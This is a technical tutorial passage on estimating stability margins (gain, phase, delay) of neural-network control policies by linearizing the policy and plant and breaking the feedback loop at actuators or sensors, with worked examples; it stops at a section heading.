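# Gain, delay and disk margins of neural-network control policies: estimation by linearization and loop-breaking

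## Feedback loops, stability margins and trained policies

A stability margin measures how much the gain, phase or delay of a feedback loop can change before the loop becomes unstable, meaning that small disturbances grow instead of dying away. Engineers compute margins because they design a controller on a model that only roughly describes the machine it will run on. The theory grew out of the telephone amplifiers of the 1920s and 1930s. Some amplifiers with strong feedback worked very well, while others howled. In 1932 Harry Nyquist of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a test for predicting which amplifiers would howl, and engineers still use it to find margins. Because the test assumes a linear controller and a neural network is nonlinear, estimating a margin for a loop that contains a network takes some extra steps, and the result needs more careful interpretation.

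### The loop, and the policy inside it

Suppose a tank of water should stay at 60 °C. A thermometer measures the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with the target (the setpoint) and sets the heater's power. The heater changes the temperature that the thermometer measures next. The heater, tank and thermometer make up the plant, which is the physical process with its actuators and sensors.

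In a feedback loop, the controller responds to the plant's output, which its own actions affect. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, justify using feedback because nobody can measure every disturbance exactly, no model matches its plant exactly, and only feedback can stabilize an unstable plant. But feedback can also make a loop unstable if the controller corrects too strongly for the speed of the loop. In one of their examples, the plant's output first moves the wrong way after every change of input, and the controller multiplies the error by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, the output settles reasonably well. At 2.5 it oscillates indefinitely with a period of 15.2 seconds, and at 3 the oscillations grow.

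A trained policy replaces the controller in this loop, and the rest of the loop is unchanged. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, write the policy as u = π(o | θ), where π turns an observation o into an action u and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, which in a neural network are the weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts θ to raise a reward, for instance one that penalizes distance from the setpoint. For chemical plants, this training almost never happens on the real equipment. Letting a half-trained policy run a production line is neither safe nor affordable, as *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) points out, so developers train on a simulator or on historic data. The weights are already fixed when the policy first controls the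 real plant.

### What travels round the loop

Classical theory describes a stable linear system by its response to sine waves. If the input is a sine wave, the output, once the initial transient fades, is a sine wave of the same frequency with a different amplitude and a shift in time. The ratio of output to input amplitude is the gain at that frequency, and the shift, expressed as an angle, is the phase. Gain and phase are the magnitude and angle of a complex number, G(jω), where ω is the frequency in radians per second and j is the square root of −1. The values of G(jω) over all frequencies make up the system's frequency response. They are found by setting s = jω in the transfer function G(s), a compact form of the system's differential equation.

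A pure delay of τ seconds leaves the amplitude of a sine wave with angular frequency ω unchanged and adds a phase lag of ωτ radians. Because the lag grows with frequency, a delay that barely affects slow signals can substantially shift the phase of fast ones.

When a signal passes through two linear systems in a row, the gains multiply and the phases add. For a plant P and a controller K, the product L = PK is called the loop transfer function. Åström and Murray (2008) explain it in *Feedback Systems* with an experiment in which one cuts the loop at some point, injects a sine wave on one side of the cut, and compares it with what arrives at the other side. The returning wave is −L times the injected one, because the controller acts on setpoint minus measurement and the subtraction flips the sign. If L equals −1, the theory's critical point, at some frequency, a wave at that frequency returns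 with the same size and phase, so the oscillation would sustain itself if one removed the signal generator and joined the two ends.

For most loops, one can tell whether the closed loop is stable by checking whether a wave that returns in step with itself returns smaller. Åström and Murray give an exception, L = 3(s+6)²/(s(s+1)²), in which a wave at 2 rad/s returns in step and twelve times larger, yet the closed loop is stable. Nyquist's criterion covers such cases. It uses the curve of L(jω) in the complex plane for all frequencies, positive and negative. If L has no unstable poles (built-in responses that grow by themselves), the closed loop is stable exactly when the curve makes no net turns round −1. If L has unstable poles, the curve must make one net counterclockwise turn round −1 for each of them.

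Margins need only the weaker fact that a stable loop, changed gradually, stays stable until the altered curve first touches −1. The closed-loop poles, which determine how fast disturbances decay or grow, also move gradually, so the loop cannot go from decay to growth without passing through a sustained oscillation. This oscillation occurs when the curve touches −1.

The closed loop has a sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L) and a complementary sensitivity T = L/(1 + L) = 1 − S. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance on the output by S. The transfer function from the setpoint to the output is T, and the one from measurement noise to the output is −T. At frequencies where L is large, S is close to zero and the loop suppresses disturbances well. Where L is close to −1, the denominator 1 + L is close to zero, so S is large and the loop amplifies disturbances. The shortest distance between the Nyquist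 curve of L and −1 is one over the peak of |S|. Skogestad and Postlethwaite advise keeping that peak below about 2.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, put the classical definitions into one frame. Insert a factor f into the loop, so that L becomes fL. The design itself corresponds to f = 1. Stability ends at the nearest f for which

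1 + f L(jω) = 0 at some frequency ω.

Different kinds of f give different margins.

If f is a positive real number g, only the gain changes. The gain margin is the range of g, from a lower limit below 1 to an upper limit above 1, within which the loop stays stable. The upper limit is one over the gain of L at the frequency where its phase is −180°. Most loops around stable plants have a lower limit of zero, since reducing the controller's gain does not destabilize them. The counterexample above is an exception, because dividing its gain by any factor between 4.5 and 12 destabilizes it. Engineers often quote gain margins in decibels, 20 log₁₀ g, so a factor of 2 is about 6 dB.

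If f = e^(−jφ), only the phase changes. The phase margin is the smallest extra lag φ that destabilizes the loop. It equals the difference between the phase of L and −180° at the gain crossover frequency ωc, where |L| = 1.

The delay margin is the smallest extra delay that destabilizes the loop. A delay τ adds a lag of ωcτ at crossover, and this uses up the phase margin when

delay margin = phase margin in radians / ωc.

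Because the delay margin is the phase margin divided by ωc, two loops with the same phase margin can tolerate very different delays. In his lecture notes *Introduction to Control*, Mirkin compares the loops √2/(10s + 1) and √2/(0.1s + 1). Their curves in the complex plane coincide, and both have a phase margin of 135°. But the first crosses over at 0.1 rad/s and the second at 10 rad/s, so the first remains stable with up to 23.6 seconds of extra delay and the second with only up to 0.236 seconds.

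Some loops have several crossover frequencies, for instance because of a resonance. The delay margin is then the smallest ratio of phase margin to crossover frequency, where the phase margin at each crossover is the extra lag needed to reach −180°. The smallest ratio may not occur at the crossover with the smallest phase margin, because a given delay adds more phase lag at higher frequencies.

Seiler and colleagues use a small third-order loop to illustrate all this:

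L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10).

One can check the numbers by hand. At s = jω the denominator is (10 − 10ω²) + j(10ω − ω³). Its imaginary part vanishes at ω = √10, about 3.16 rad/s, where L = 25/(10 − 100) = −0.278. The upper gain margin is therefore 1/0.278 = 3.6, and the lower limit is zero. The gain falls to 1 at 1.78 rad/s, where the phase is −150.9°, which leaves a phase margin of 29.1°, or 0.508 radians. Dividing this by 1.78 rad/s gives a delay margin of about 0.285 seconds. The closed loop is stable, but it has a pair of poles at −0.33 ± 1.91j, so it oscillates at about two radians per second, and each peak is roughly a third the height of the one before.

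These allowances are linked, so using up part of one can reduce another. Lessard's course notes *Stability margins* give the example of a loop that can tolerate about 20 dB of extra gain. Adding 10 dB moves the gain crossover to a higher frequency, where there is more phase lag, so the phase margin shrinks along with the gain margin.

### What the margins are for

The simulator will not match the plant exactly. A worn heater delivers less power than its data sheet specifies, which is a gain error. A sensor in a thick sleeve responds late and smoothly, which is a lag error. Mirkin's example of pure delay is a steel mill where the thickness gauge can only sit some distance downstream of the rolls, so every reading is already old. Networks add their own delays in sampling, coding and transmission. The gain margin directly measures how much gain error the loop can tolerate, and the delay margin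 how much pure delay. Skogestad and Postlethwaite work out one case in full, using the wrong-way plant from above and a standard proportional-integral controller (one that also acts on the accumulated error) tuned by a well-known recipe. The gain margin is 1.63 and the phase margin is 19.4°. Adding 1.44 seconds of delay makes the loop unstable, even though the process's two time constants are 5 and 10 seconds. They judge these margins too small.

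Such mismatch is common for trained policies. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a controller that was moved from a simulator to a real factory energy system. The developers had calibrated the simulator on measured data, but several fitted parameters still ended up at the limits of their allowed ranges, a sign of errors in the model or the measurements. The policy still ran stably there, but a stable run does not show how close the system came to instability. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, warn that controllers from reinforcement learning can be sensitive to model mismatch, and that industry often hesitates to adopt them because of safety concerns. A stability margin would at least give developers and plant operators a number to discuss. For example, if a policy tolerates 0.3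 seconds of extra delay and the plant's network can add 0.5 seconds, the policy should not be deployed.

The usual rule of thumb is a gain margin of 6 dB in either direction and a phase margin of 45°. Skogestad and Postlethwaite accept a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 30°, Åström and Murray consider 2 to 5 and 30° to 60° reasonable, and the textbook *Process Control* recommends at least 2.5 and 60°. This variation is to be expected because each recommendation includes a guess about how wrong the model is, which depends on the plant.

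The margin a loop needs also depends on frequency, and the rule can fail for this reason. Seiler and colleagues compare the measured frequency responses of many hard disk drives with a simple design model. The model fits up to 2 or 3 rad/s (on a rescaled frequency axis), but above that the drives scatter around it in both gain and phase. A phase margin of 45° might be adequate for a loop that crosses over below 2 rad/s. At a higher crossover it is no longer enough, because the drives may differ from the model by more than the margin allows. The third-order loop's gain margin of 3.6, or 11 dB, easily satisfies the rule, though its phase margin of 29.1° does not. If its model were trustworthy only up to 2 rad/s, even the gain margin would be unreliable, because it is determined by the loop's behaviour at 3.16 rad/s. The hard drives also differ from their model in gain and phase at the same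 time, a kind of error that disk margins cover but neither classical margin does.

### Why a neural policy does not fit the definitions

Everything above depends on L, which exists only if the plant and controller are both linear, and a neural network is not linear. Take a single tanh unit, a common component whose output levels off at ±1, with an input weight of 5. A sine wave of height 0.01 comes out about five times larger and still looks like a sine wave, but one of height 1 comes out as a nearly square wave of height 1. No single complex number per frequency can describe the unit's response to both. The gain also depends on the value the input varies around. The slope of the unit is 5 around zero and 0.13 around 0.5, so with the same linear plant, the upper gain margin for small signals would differ between those two conditions by a factor of almost forty.

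Some stability-margin terms also apply to neural-network policies. Turchetta and colleagues define a policy's gain margin as how far a factor κ multiplying its action can move before the system becomes unstable, and its delay margin as how old its observations can be before the same happens. Neither definition uses L, so both make sense for a network. Phase is harder to extend to networks because it is defined for sine waves, which a nonlinear policy distorts. As Turchetta and colleagues note, these margins are easy to compute for linear systems but hard to derive for nonlinear ones, where stability is generally local: a loop may settle after a small disturbance but diverge after a large one.

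Current research still relies on results for linear controllers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains a policy on a plant without delay, then deploys it with a Smith predictor, which uses a model of the plant to compensate for a known delay. The paper's classical robustness conditions apply to a fixed linear controller, while a separate condition covers a policy with a bounded slope in a different delayed system.

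Linear tools are still useful because, as Skogestad and Postlethwaite point out, a working controller holds the plant near its operating point, or steady state, where a linear model is accurate. A working policy does the same, so the loop meets only a small, nearly straight piece of the network's curve. Replacing that piece and the plant's own curves with their tangents makes it possible to define L again, along with the margins that follow from it. These local margins are good for small deviations but sometimes misleading for larger ones. They also depend heavily on where one takes the tangent, because a network's slope can change as much as that of the tanh unit did.

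## Finding the operating point and differentiating the policy

Linearization describes a loop near one point, so the first step is to find the operating point, where the plant and policy are both at rest. The second is to differentiate the policy there, and the third is to combine its slope with the plant's. One small loop can illustrate all three steps and most of the ways they go wrong.

### A four-unit policy on a process with dead time

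Take a process whose output y obeys

dy/dt = −y(t) + u(t − 0.2),

with time in minutes. If the input u stays constant, y approaches u and covers about 63% of the distance in the first minute. The delay of 0.2 minutes is the dead time, which might come from a length of pipe between a valve and a sensor.

The policy receives the error e = r − y, where r is the setpoint, and has four hidden units:

u = 4 relu(e) − 4 relu(−e) + 8 relu(e − 0.5) − 8 relu(−e − 0.5).

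The function relu(x), very common in neural networks, equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first two terms add up to 4e. The other two are zero until the error exceeds 0.5 in magnitude, and then they add 8 to the slope, so the policy has a slope of 4 for smaller errors and 12 for larger ones. These weights are round numbers and not the result of training, but a trained policy could easily have this shape, with a steeper slope far from the setpoint than near it.

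### Where the loop comes to rest

For a plant dx/dt = f(x, u) with state x and a policy u = π(x), the resting states are the solutions of

f(x, π(x)) = 0.

The state the designer wanted is usually not an equilibrium of the closed loop. The designer knows which action would hold the plant there, but the network only approximates that action, so the loop drifts and settles at a different state. Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, therefore use a root-finding algorithm to find the equilibrium before they test stability.

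In the small example, nothing changes at rest, so the dead time has no effect and the plant's output equals its input, y = u. Since e = r − y, the operating point satisfies r − e = u(e). On the gentle part of the policy, u = 4e, so e = r/5 for setpoints up to 2.5. On the steep part, u = 12e − 4, so e = (r + 4)/13. At r = 0 the error is zero. At r = 2 it is 0.4 and the output is 1.6. At r = 2.5 the error is 0.5, exactly at a kink, and at r = 3 it is 0.538, with an output of 2.462.

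Larger systems need a numerical solver. Newton's method replaces the equation with its tangent, solves that, and repeats. For r = 3, starting from e = 0.4, it moves to 0.6 and then reaches 0.538. Running a simulation until it settles is simpler, but it finds only stable resting states, so it misses the unstable ones that a stability check should catch. A network can also create several resting states, so it makes sense to start the solver from more than one point.

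The distance between the resting state and the target varies widely. *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability* (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2022) reports that when standard networks flew a simulated fixed-wing drone, the resting states were often far from the target, which in the physical system means a lasting error in altitude, course or attitude. In one simulation, the drone followed the optimal trajectory closely, then suddenly lost stability and settled in an undesired steady state.

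The classical way to remove a steady-state error is to add an integrator, which sums the error over time and feeds the sum to the controller. The loop can then settle only where the error is zero, since otherwise the sum keeps changing. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) describes steady-state error as an open problem in reinforcement-learning control and treats the integrator as an additional environment state. The linearization should also treat the sum as a state, with its own row and column in the state matrix.

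But a policy given an integrator may not use it. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning*, trained policies to control the water level in a pair of tanks. When they trained on a single fixed model, the policy learned the right action for each setpoint, and its output did not depend on the integrated error. When they trained on many versions of the model at once, the policy had to use the integrator. Linearization can detect a policy that ignores its integrator, because the closed-loop matrix of a sampled system then has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. With such a policy, if the plant settles away from the setpoint, the integrated error keeps growing and the full loop has no equilibrium.

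When an integrator leaks, the error need not be zero in steady state. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, trained a policy in a simulator and flew it on a real fixed-wing drone. Their integrator keeps 99% of its value at each step and adds the new error, so in steady state it equals 100 times the error. In flight, the drone showed a consistent steady-state error that the simulator had not predicted.

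### The policy Jacobian

The policy Jacobian has one row for each action and one column for each input, and each entry is the derivative of that action with respect to that input. Automatic differentiation, which the software that trains a network already performs, computes the Jacobian by applying the chain rule to every operation in the program. The result is exact up to rounding wherever the policy has a derivative.

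The function to differentiate is the whole path from physical measurement to physical action, which is usually longer than the network. Most networks work on rescaled data. If the inputs are divided by the entries of a diagonal matrix S_in and the outputs multiplied by those of S_out, then

∂u/∂x = S_out J S_in⁻¹,

where J is the Jacobian of the bare network. Suppose the policy for a heated tank divides the temperature by 5 °C and multiplies its output by 10 kW, and the bare network has a slope of −0.8. The real slope is −0.8 × 10/5 = −1.6 kW per °C. Anyone who forgets the scaling gets the loop gain wrong by a factor of two, and every gain margin with it. Bøhn and colleagues normalize each measurement with running estimates of its mean and variance, and such estimates have to be frozen at their deployed values before anyone differentiates. Learned plant models need the same conversion. Kumar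 and Barth (2026), in *Control-Oriented Learning for Dynamic Tracking and Stability Analysis of Soft Pneumatic Actuators*, fit a model of a soft robot arm in normalized units, and multiply by the standard deviations to recover how far the tip moves per unit of pressure.

The path also includes any limits on the action. A hard clip has slope 1 inside its limits and 0 outside, while a tanh output layer flattens gradually, like the tanh unit described earlier. Suppose a valve opening is 5 + 5 tanh(z), which ranges from 0 to 10. A loop that rests at 9.9 has a twenty-fifth of its mid-range gain, other things being equal, so its upper gain margin looks 25 times larger. That margin is correct for tiny signals, but it applies when the valve is almost fully open and the policy barely adjusts it. A different setpoint or a small change in load can restore the full slope.

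Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues avoid this at the target by using a smooth saturation curve that has slope 1 at the intended resting action and flattens only towards the limits. This works when the loop rests near that action, and they also design the network so that it does.

### The closed-loop matrix

Near a resting state, a small deviation δx obeys dδx/dt = A δx, with

A = A_s + A_N, where A_s = ∂f/∂x and A_N = (∂f/∂u)(∂π/∂x).

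Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, write the matrix this way to separate the plant's own dynamics, A_s, from the network's feedback, A_N. The eigenvalues λ of A are the closed-loop poles, and each contributes a component of the deviation that changes as exp(λt). Small deviations die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and some grow if any has a positive one. If none is positive but at least one is zero, the linearization cannot determine stability.

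When the policy saturates, its slope is near zero, so A_N nearly vanishes and A is approximately A_s. A stable plant then passes the test even though the policy provides almost no feedback, and an unstable plant fails.

In the small example A_s is −1. The policy's slope with respect to y is −4 on the gentle part, since the error falls when y rises, and without dead time A would be −5. With dead time, the feedback acts on a deviation that is 0.2 minutes old. Izzo and colleagues handle delayed feedback by solving

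det(A_s + A_N exp(−λτ) − λI) = 0

in place of the ordinary eigenvalue equation, where τ is the delay and I the identity matrix. For the example this becomes λ = −1 − 4 exp(−0.2λ). It has infinitely many solutions, and the ones that decay most slowly are −2.67 ± 6.62j. So the loop is stable at r = 2, but it swings with a period of about 0.95 minutes where the delay-free matrix predicts a smooth return. Leaving out the dead time is worse on the steep part, where it gives a reassuring −13 for a loop that is in fact unstable.

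### Twenty-seven networks that hover

Izzo and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. Its state consists of two position coordinates, two velocity components and the tilt, and the policy sets the thrust and the rate of rotation. They based the model on data from a small commercial drone weighing 0.389 kg. They trained networks with 1 to 9 hidden layers, each 50, 100 or 200 units wide, to imitate the optimal actions for flying to the origin and stopping there with the least control effort. The training data contained 11.8 million state-action pairs from 200,000 optimal flights, which started at random positions within 10 m of the origin in each direction.

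Each flight reaches the target with a different final action, so the optimal action there has no unique value, and a network trained on these contradictory examples tends to learn something near their average. The team therefore replaced the final action of every flight with the one that holds the quadcopter still, about 42% of full thrust and no rotation. The optimal policy is also discontinuous at the target, so it cannot be linearized there and has no linear margins. The networks that imitate it can be linearized and do have linear margins, because the team used smooth activation functions, with softplus (a smoothed version of relu) in the hidden layers and tanh at the output.

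The resting states lay between 0.001 and 0.01 from the origin, which is small compared with starting positions up to 10 m away. The team located each one, shifted the coordinates to it and computed the five eigenvalues, which all had negative real parts for every network. The slowest deviation took between 0.59 and 2.54 seconds to shrink to a tenth of its initial size. The team found no clear relationship between these times and the network's depth or width, but the loops tolerated much longer delays when the network had a single hidden layer.

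Imitation does not always produce this result. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues ran the same eigenvalue test on a fluid-like system with 64 states that is unstable without control. Standard networks became locally stable on that system only after training to high accuracy on a large data set, and on the fixed-wing drone even well-trained ones sometimes failed. They trained the drone networks on 32 to 256 flights, compared with 200,000 for the quadcopter. This may explain part of the difference, but the plants are different too.

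A policy's accuracy is a poor guide to the eigenvalues because accuracy measures the policy's output values, while the eigenvalues depend on its slope at the operating point. An error that rises from −0.01 to +0.01 over a distance of 0.02 hardly affects the average accuracy, but it changes the slope by 1.

A designer can fix the policy's resting state and slope in advance. In one of their designs, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues subtract the network's value and tangent at the target from its output, then add a linear-quadratic regulator, the linear controller that is optimal for a quadratic cost. Regardless of training, the policy then rests at the target with the regulator's slope, and all such policies were locally stable. *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) gives a trained network the same slope by changing only the weights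 and biases of the last layer. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), a network for animated characters takes only the reference motion as input and outputs a feedback matrix that multiplies the state. That matrix is the slope, so no differentiation is needed.

### Kinks

At zero, relu has a slope of 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains that any value from 0 to 1 is a valid subgradient at that point, meaning the slope of a line that touches the curve there and never rises above it. Software has to return a single value, and both TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0, according to *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020).

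The derivative assigned at a kink rarely matters much for training, but it can make a stability margin badly wrong. At r = 0 the small example rests at e = 0, where its first two units are both at their kinks. The policy is linear there, with slope 4. Automatic differentiation assigns each unit a derivative of 0 and returns a total slope of 0, which would imply a loop with no feedback and an infinite gain margin. Assigning 1 would give a slope of 8, and only assigning one half gives the right slope. The result also depends on how the programmer wrote the function. The expression relu(−x) + x equals relu(x) everywhere, but with the usual convention its computed derivative at zero is 1 instead of 0.

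In exact arithmetic, a network with generic weights will almost never rest exactly on a kink, but at limited precision exact zeros are more common than one would expect. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, found that the convention for relu's derivative at zero noticeably changed the computed gradients of image classifiers around half of the time at 32-bit precision. Some control designs also deliberately leave out the biases (the constants added inside each unit), as Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) do in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, so that the network does not shift the equilibrium away from zero. This is harmless with tanh units, but with relu units it puts every kink exactly at the resting state.

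The kink at e = 0.5, by contrast, is a real change in the policy's slope, which is 4 on one side and 12 on the other. Automatic differentiation returns 4 without a warning. No single linearization describes the loop at r = 2.5, so an analysis should report both slopes and a margin for each.

### Noise, memory and sampling

Many reinforcement-learning policies are random during training. The network outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, and the program draws the action from it. Differentiating one drawn action gives a Jacobian that changes from draw to draw, because σ usually depends on the state as well. Differentiating the mean action avoids this, provided that the deployed policy uses the mean action. Bøhn and colleagues compute the action as tanh(μ + σξ), where ξ is random noise, and set σ to zero in flight, so they would differentiate tanh(μ). The average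 of the noisy actions is a slightly different, flatter function of μ, so a policy that keeps its noise after deployment has a lower average slope than tanh(μ) suggests.

A policy with memory is harder to handle because it is a dynamic system, which one slope cannot describe. The drone policy, for example, receives the last ten sets of measurements, taken 50 times a second and including its own previous outputs. Suppose a policy computes 10 times the current error minus 6 times the previous one. Its gain is 4 for a constant error but 16 for an error that flips sign at every step. The Jacobian still holds all the information if one keeps the derivative for each past measurement separate and treats the stored values as extra states. Kumar and Barth do this with their soft arm, where three position coordinates at the present step and each of the two before it make nine states.

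A recurrent policy carries its own internal state from step to step. Junnarkar and colleagues write such a policy as a linear system connected to a set of activation functions. Linearizing this form only requires replacing each activation function with its slope at the resting state. The internal state must also be at rest, so the root-finding problem has to solve for it too, and the closed-loop matrix needs rows and columns for it.

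Nearly all deployed policies are also sampled, meaning they read the sensors at fixed intervals and hold the action in between. The plant is then x_(t+1) = f(x_t, u_t), and a resting state satisfies f(x, π(x)) = x. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) gives the derivative over one step as the plant Jacobian plus the input Jacobian times the policy Jacobian. Over many steps these derivatives multiply. At a resting state they are all the same matrix, so a small deviation shrinks if the powers of that matrix do, which requires all its eigenvalues to have magnitude below 1.

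Sampling makes dead time easy to include. If the four-unit policy acted only once every 0.2 minutes, each action would reach the process exactly one step late, and the previous action would become a second state. With v as the previous action's deviation from rest and a policy slope of 4, the deviations obey

δy_(t+1) = 0.819 δy_t + 0.181 v_t,  v_(t+1) = −4 δy_t.

The eigenvalues are 0.41 ± 0.75j, with magnitude 0.85, so this loop is stable too. Its response decays by a factor of 0.85 every 0.2 minutes, compared with about 0.59 in the continuous loop. Holding the action fixed between samples while the state changes makes the decay much slower. A linearization that ignores the sampling would miss this effect.

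### Checking the slope with finite differences

All these errors are easy to make and hard to spot in code, so it helps to compute the slope a second way. The central difference [π(x + h) − π(x − h)]/(2h) uses only the inputs and outputs of the whole controller, so it includes the scaling and clipping. For the small example, it gives the following slopes.

| Setpoint r | Error e at rest | True slope | Automatic differentiation | Difference, h = 0.01 | Difference, h = 0.2 |
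|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 below, 12 above | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.538 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.8 |

Only the second and fourth rows agree at the small step. At r = 0 the disagreement shows that the zero is false. At r = 2.5 the central difference is 8, but the policy doesn't have that slope anywhere. Finding the slopes on either side, 4 and 12, requires separate left and right differences. The larger step shows how close a kink is. At r = 2 the slope of 4 is correct, but a step of 0.2 reaches the steep part.

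Very small steps can also give a wrong slope, because they amplify rounding error. At 32-bit precision, an output near 1 carries a rounding error of roughly 10⁻⁷, and dividing by a step of 10⁻⁶ can turn this into an error of 0.1 in the slope. A practical check is to try several steps, each perhaps ten times smaller than the last, and look for a range over which the slope stays the same.

The drone policy shows why the range matters. Bøhn and colleagues took its tangent at level flight and compared the slopes with the gains of a standard autopilot. The slope for the roll error was 1.27, against the autopilot's 1.63, and the slope for the pitch error was −3.32, against −1.08. The slopes for the two integrators were about ten times smaller than the autopilot's and had the opposite sign, so the policy appears to push the accumulated error the wrong way. This happens only in a small region around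 level flight. Further out the response curve bends back, and the team concluded that a straight line fitted over a larger region would describe it better. The tangent still applies to the smallest deviations, but the wider fit better describes the response to ordinary gusts. The team also took the tangent at zero error, while the real drone flew with a steady-state error and so operated at a different point on the curve, which is another reason for caution.

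When the simulator is noisy or has many kinks, individual finite differences vary too much to be useful. *Stochastic Multiple Shooting Trajectory Optimization via Sequential Local Policy Evaluation* (2026) estimates plant Jacobians in such cases by randomly perturbing states and inputs around the chosen point and fitting a linear model to the results by least squares. The same method works for a policy. The width of the random perturbations then replaces the step size, and it also needs to be tried at several values.

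## Breaking the loop and computing gain, phase and delay margins

Once the plant and policy are both linearized about the operating point, one can cut the loop, compute the loop transfer function L, and read the margins from it. These margins describe errors at the point where the loop is cut. A cut at the actuator shows how far the heater's power can stray from the command before the loop becomes unstable, while a cut at a sensor shows how wrong or late that one reading can be.

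### Cutting at the actuator

Near the operating point, the plant's state obeys dδx/dt = A_s δx + B δu, where A_s = ∂f/∂x as before and B = ∂f/∂u. Cut the connection between policy and actuator, and inject a small signal u_in on the plant side. The state moves by (sI − A_s)⁻¹B u_in, and the policy multiplies this by its Jacobian J to produce an action. By the negative-feedback convention, the signal returning to the cut equals −L u_in, so

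L(s) = −J (sI − A_s)⁻¹ B.

J has one row per action and B has one column per action. A policy with a single action therefore gives a scalar L, whether it reads two measurements or two hundred. For the four-unit policy at r = 0, where J = −4, this gives, with the dead time included,

L(s) = 4 e^(−0.2s)/(s + 1).

If a policy reads past measurements, J depends on frequency. The earlier example, which computes 10 times the current error minus 6 times the previous one, becomes 10 − 6z⁻¹, where z⁻¹ is a delay of one sampling interval.

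*Control of Linear Dynamical Systems with Operational Constraints* (2026) builds L in the same way for a controller that switches on extra feedback near its limits. It computes margins with the switches fixed in each possible combination. A ReLU network allows the same approach, since each combination of active and inactive units has its own slope and L. A large network has too many combinations to list, but only those near the operating point matter for a local margin.

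L must also include everything else between the cut's two ends, such as filters, motor lags and communication delays. Svedlund, Cronrath and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Data-Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show that omitting even a small lag can matter. They learned linear policies for a servo motor from its angle and speed, sampled every 0.1 time units, and ignored an extra lag in the motor. They then made each policy as fast as possible while keeping the peak of |S| at or below 1.7 and the peak of |T| at or below 1.3. Without the extra lag, the shortest rise time was 0.22 time units. With a lag of only 0.01, it was 2.97 for a policy learned directly from data and 0.31 for one designed on an estimated model. Margins computed without the lag would not show that the policies needed to be slower.

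### Cutting at a sensor

A policy that reads several measurements has a separate loop through each sensor, and the margins there can differ from those at the actuator. For example, suppose a policy pushes a 1 kg mass on a frictionless track and linearizes to u = −x − v, where x is the position and v the velocity. Breaking the loop at the actuator, the position sensor or the velocity sensor gives a different delay margin in each case.

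| Cut | L | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator | (s + 1)/s² | 0.71 s |
| Velocity sensor, position loop closed | s/(s² + 1) | 0.97 s |
| Position sensor, velocity loop closed | 1/(s² + s) | 1.15 s |

A slow actuator delays both the position and velocity corrections. If only the position sensor is slow, the velocity correction still arrives on time and damps the motion, so the loop tolerates more delay. An engineer assessing the network link to the actuator therefore needs the delay margin at the actuator, while one replacing the position sensor needs the margin for that sensor alone.

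The actuator cut can also miss parts of the controller. The aircraft controller in *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) includes a disturbance observer, which estimates outside forces by comparing measurements that should agree. A signal injected at the actuator moves those measurements consistently, so the estimate stays at zero and L is the same with or without the observer. If one of the compared sensors has a gain error, the measurements disagree and the estimate is no longer zero. L includes this effect only when the loop is cut at that sensor.

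MathWorks' *Stability Margins of a Simulink Model* compares breaking the loop at the actuator with breaking it at a sensor, using an airframe model with one fin and two sensors. At the fin, the loop tolerates gain factors from 0.16 to 17.7 and has a phase margin of 44.5°. At the pitch-rate sensor, with the other sensor's loop closed, the range is 0.35 to 17.4 and the smaller of the two phase margins is 52.6°. The loop therefore tolerates less loss of gain at the pitch-rate sensor than at the fin, even though its phase margin is larger there.

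### Several actions

With two actions, the actuator cut gives a 2-by-2 matrix L, whose entry L_ij is the response of action i to a signal injected at action j. To find the classical margins of the first action, cut only its connection and leave the second loop working. The scalar loop is then

ℓ₁ = L₁₁ − L₁₂L₂₁/(1 + L₂₂).

The second term is the path that leaves through the first actuator, passes round the second loop, and returns. Using L₁₁ alone would mean analysing a plant whose second action is frozen. That plant might be unstable even though the real loop is stable, or it might look safer than the real one. MATLAB's *allmargin* keeps the other loops closed automatically when given the whole matrix. These margins still cover errors in only one channel at a time, and simultaneous errors need the disk margins described in a later section.

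One can also find gain limits without L. *Wing Rock* multiplies one channel by a factor g, keeps the others closed, and computes the closed-loop eigenvalues. The limit is the g at which an eigenvalue first reaches the stability boundary. Seiler and colleagues describe the same boundary with the condition 1 + gL = 0 and note that bisection can locate it by repeatedly halving an interval between a stable and an unstable g.

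A search like this can miss an unstable band, so *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) defines the gain margin as the unbroken interval of stable factors that contains 1. For example, the earlier loop 3(s+6)²/(s(s+1)²) is unstable only for factors between 0.083 and 0.22. A search that tries only 1 and 0.05 finds the loop stable at both and could wrongly report every factor between them as stable.

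### The sign of L

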